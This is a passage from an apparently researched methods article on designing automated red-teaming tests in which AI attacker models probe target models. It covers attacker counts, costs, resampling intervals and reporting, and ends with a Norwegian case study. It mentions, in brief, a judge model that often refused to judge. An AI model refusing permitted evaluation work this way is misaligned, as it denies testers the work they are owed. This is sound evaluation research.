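With unlimited items and runs, only the first term remains, and four attackers would use up the whole allowance. A real test, with limited items and runs, therefore needs more than four. With 100 items and one run per pair, the items contribute 0.0006 and the other three terms add up to $0.0114/n_a$, so the testers need $0.0114/0.0019 = 6$ attackers.

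The answer depends heavily on $V(a)$. In the right half of the table, $V(a)$ is a quarter as large, 0.0025, so the standard deviation between attackers is 5 points instead of 10. $V(e)$ is larger by the same amount that $V(a)$ is smaller, which keeps the total variance of a single run at 0.21. Every design has one run per pair and a standard error of 5 points.

| Attackers | Items, $V(a)=0.010$ | Conversations | Items, $V(a)=0.0025$ | Conversations |
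|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Not possible | – | 107 | 214 |
| 3 | Not possible | – | 66 | 198 |
| 4 | Not possible | – | 52 | 208 |
| 5 | 176 | 880 | 45 | 225 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 41 | 246 |
| 8 | 62 | 496 | 36 | 288 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 34 | 340 |

With the larger component, the cheapest designs have eight to ten attackers and about 500 conversations. With the smaller one, three attackers and about 200 conversations are enough. Testers with exactly 100 items need three attackers instead of six, and two would come close, at 5.1 points.

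These designs set the standard error, but a test with few attackers needs a larger multiplier to convert that standard error into a confidence interval. For six attackers and 100 items, Satterthwaite's approximation gives about 8.6 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% interval is then about ±11.4 points, compared with ±9.8 points using the usual multiplier of 1.96.

A comparison between two targets needs its own calculation. With the illustrative interaction components, 100 shared items and one run per pair, five attackers are enough to detect a 10-point difference at the usual 95% threshold. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 30 attackers, or 3,000 conversations per target. Anand recommends publishing the smallest detectable difference alongside the measured one, which would let readers see when a gap is too small for the test to detect.

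Anand's study also gives a measured example of added items no longer helping, though for judges rather than attackers. He calculated how many judges or items MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, needs under its own scoring instructions. Two judges with 30 items were as reliable as one judge with 77 items (a reliability coefficient of 0.75). Reaching 0.78 took three judges with 30 items or one judge with 209 items. One judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of items, because extra items don't reduce the system-by-judge interaction. Extra items also don't reduce the target-by-attacker interaction in a safety test.

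Anand gained more from changing the scoring method than from adding items. With a generic scoring guide, MT-Bench needed 18 judges to reach 0.80 with 30 items and three runs. With its own instructions, scale and reference answers, it needed three judges. When the judges instead chose the better of two answers, one judge was enough. Clearer instructions for attackers might also reduce the differences between them, but no published test has measured this.

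### When another attacker is worth the money

Suppose that testers have run five attackers on 100 items once each and have some money left. The table uses the original components.

| Addition | Extra conversations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.4 points |
| A second run of every pair | 500 | 5.3 points |
| 100 more items | 500 | 4.9 points |
| A sixth attacker | 100 | 5.0 points |
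| Five more attackers | 500 | 4.2 points |

Adding a sixth attacker would reduce the standard error more than unlimited runs would, since unlimited runs would reduce it only to 5.2 points. If attackers cost nothing to set up, new ones are always at least as good as the same number of repeated runs, because they average out differences between attackers as well as chance variation.

Setting up an attacker does cost something, since testers have to get access to the model, write its instructions and check its conversations. Let $F$ be this cost and $K$ the cost of running one attacker once through all the items. For a fixed set of items and a fixed budget, two runs per pair with fewer attackers are better than one run with more attackers only if

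$$\frac{F}{K} > \frac{2\,[\,n_i V(a) + V(ai)\,]}{V(e)}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is about 19. If one pass through the items costs \$50, a second run is the better purchase only if setting up an attacker costs more than about \$940. With the smaller attacker component, the threshold is about \$240.

Adding runs makes more sense if the claim concerns only the attackers already in the test, or if chance variation is unusually large. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, the variance between repeated trials exceeded the variance between scenarios on all nine metrics. When trials vary this much, repeating existing scenarios loses less precision relative to writing new ones. But *EVA-Bench* doesn't measure safety, and its analysis doesn't estimate variance between attackers.

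The price of a conversation depends on how much the attacker reads and writes. Gautam and colleagues counted an average of 422,000 tokens for one run of SimpleAudit, which appears to mean one pass through its eight scenarios. The target used 48% of the tokens, the attacker 34% and the judge 18%. Petri used 717,000 tokens, 65% of them by the attacker, which also uses tools and keeps rereading a growing set of notes. Almost two thirds of the Petri attacker's tokens were repeated text read from a cache. Providers often discount cached tokens, so the attacker's share of the cost may be below 65%.

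If an attacker's tokens cost ten times as much as the other models', a SimpleAudit conversation costs about 4.1 times as much as at equal prices. A sixth attacker at that price would cost as much as 406 ordinary conversations, but in the example it would still be a better purchase than 500 repeated runs. In Petri, the same price difference makes a conversation about 6.9 times as expensive before any discount.

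Adding a judge costs much less than adding an attacker, because the judge can score the saved conversations. A second judge that uses as many tokens as the first adds 18% to the cost of a SimpleAudit test, while doubling the number of attackers on the same items doubles the cost of the conversations.

Testers can also save money by giving each item to only one attacker. *CyclicJudge* (2026) does this with judges, which take turns so that each scores an equal share of the responses. With attackers, the first item would go to the first attacker, the second to the second, and so on. Eight attackers sharing 160 items would reach a standard error of 5 points with 160 conversations, compared with 496 when every attacker is given every item. But this design needs 98 more items, and testers can no longer separate an attacker's effect on an item from the item's own difficulty. It therefore suits the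 main test better than the pilot. If there are several targets, each item should go to the same attacker for all of them.

### Choosing the attackers

Attackers from different companies are more informative than several versions of one model. In 2025, Anthropic audited OpenAI's models using thousands of simulated interactions produced by an agent based on its own model, Claude. That many interactions can uncover many kinds of failure, but they don't show how attackers from other companies would have performed. Under the illustrative split between families used earlier, a test with one family has a standard error of at least 7.7 points, however many conversations it includes.

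A panel of attackers from several model families has a measured spread that includes differences a single-family test would miss. Mixing families doesn't necessarily reduce the number of attackers a test needs, though. In Anand's study, it didn't reduce the number of judges needed, even though judges from different families disagreed more.

The attackers' capabilities should suit the targets and the claim the test is meant to support. Slater and colleagues' two attackers differed in capability, guardrails and company, so their experiment can't show which of these caused a difference in results. A larger panel could include strong and moderate attackers from each of several model families. If the targets differ widely in robustness, no single level of attacker capability will keep all the failure rates away from 0% and 100%.

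Every target, including any added later, should face the same attackers and items. This can be difficult if a provider changes or withdraws an attacker available only through an API. Open-weight attackers avoid this problem because testers can keep a copy.

An attacker related to one of the targets can make a comparison unfair. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, all three models did better against themselves than their average results predicted. Testers can exclude such attackers, include one for every target, or report the comparison with and without them. Slater and colleagues took a similar precaution with their judges, replacing Claude Sonnet 5, which often refused to judge, with three models from families that had supplied neither an attacker nor a target.

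A company can also make its model look safer by choosing weak attackers for the test. Gautam and colleagues argue that the test's developer should be independent of the companies whose models it compares. They also want the attacker named and the test released, so that an outside reviewer can rerun the test with a stronger attacker and publish a different result.

### Intervals from resampling

Bootstrapping estimates the error of a result by drawing new samples from the data already collected. For a crossed test with one target, the procedure is:

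1. Draw $n_a$ attackers at random from the tested attackers, allowing repeats.
2. Draw $n_i$ items in the same way.
3. Collect all the runs for the chosen attackers and items, counting repeated ones each time they appear, and calculate the failure rate.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the rates as the interval.

To compare two targets, testers use the same drawn attackers and items for both and calculate the difference for each draw. If the claim is only about the named attackers, testers keep all of those attackers and draw only the items.

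Drawing individual conversations would be easier, but it would give roughly the binomial interval, which ignores variation from the choice of attacker. Messing measured the effect of a similar omission with judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. He calculated 95% intervals from one judge and one wording of its instructions, then checked how often they contained the average over three judges and five wordings. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but fell to 78% with 2,000.

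Resampling whole attackers gives unreliable intervals when there are only three. One resample in 27 (3.7%) consists of the least successful attacker three times, and another one in 27 consists of the most successful attacker three times. Both shares exceed 2.5%, so if the noise in each attacker's rate is negligible, the 95% interval runs from the lowest measured rate to the highest. If attackers' true rates are distributed symmetrically, that range contains the population mean only 75% of the time. Assuming normally distributed rates, coverage rises to roughly 84% with five attackers and 90% with ten.

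In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the three attackers succeeded in 5.4%, 12.1% and 16.8% of their battles. Resampling the attackers would give an interval of 5.4% to 16.8%, while a standard $t$ interval, which accounts for the uncertainty in the variance estimate, runs from 0% to about 26%. Neither interval includes the error from the choice of scenarios. With so few attackers, testers should use the wider interval or report each attacker separately.

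### What to report

There is no settled format for reporting these tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Anand found that, among papers that use a language-model judge to compare systems, only about 20% stated whether the evaluation had been repeated, and 46% reported any uncertainty.

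Readers need to know what a reported interval covers. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's election-integrity results as slightly lower than its predecessor's but "within the margin of error". A margin for repeated runs would be narrower than one for new items or attackers. In a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on a wider population of questions. NIST explains that the two require different methods for estimating uncertainty. The same distinction applies between results for a fixed set of attackers and results for a wider population of attackers.

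The table below lists what a report on a multi-turn test should contain and applies the list to a Norwegian case study by Gautam and colleagues at the research institute Simula and its partners. The study compared four sizes of Borealis with four sizes of Gemma 3.

| What to report | The Norwegian case study |
|---|---|
| Attacker version and prompt | Names the attacker, a compressed 122B Qwen3.5 model, which was also the judge; the code and configuration files are public |
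| Sampling settings | The paper refers readers to an appendix for decoding settings and seeds |
| Budget | 36 scenarios, five turns and ten reruns; no mention of retries or restarts |
| Stopping and scoring rules | A fixed number of turns; the judge grades the whole conversation on a five-level severity scale |
| Attacker refusals | No count in the description of the study |
| Results per attacker | Only one attacker |
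| What the interval covers | Reruns with the same scenarios, attacker and judge |

The case study discloses more than most of the tests described so far. Gautam and colleagues limit their claims to this set of scenarios, this attacker and this judge, so their measure of error matches their claim. But a public agency choosing a model might also want to know whether another attacker would reverse the models' ranking. Gautam and colleagues' list of minimum disclosures includes how sensitive the results are to the judge but not to the attacker, although they call the attacker the crucial design choice.

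The larger gaps between Borealis and Gemma are more likely to hold with a different attacker. Borealis scored 14.2 points higher than Gemma at the 4B size, 7.0 points higher at 12B and 6.0 points higher at 27B. With one attacker, the target-by-attacker interaction adds an error of $\sqrt{2V(ta)}$ to each gap. Even with no other error, an interaction with a standard deviation of 2.2 points would make the 6.0-point gap statistically insignificant. For the 14.2-point gap, the standard deviation would have to be 5.1 points. The interaction in *Adaptive Adversaries* had a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, but that was for failure rates, not severity scores.

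The original comparison took 2,880 conversations (eight targets, 36 scenarios and ten reruns). Adding three attackers, each running every scenario once against every target, would take only 864 more. With four attackers, the estimate of the interaction would still be rough, but an agency could see whether Borealis stayed ahead with each of them.
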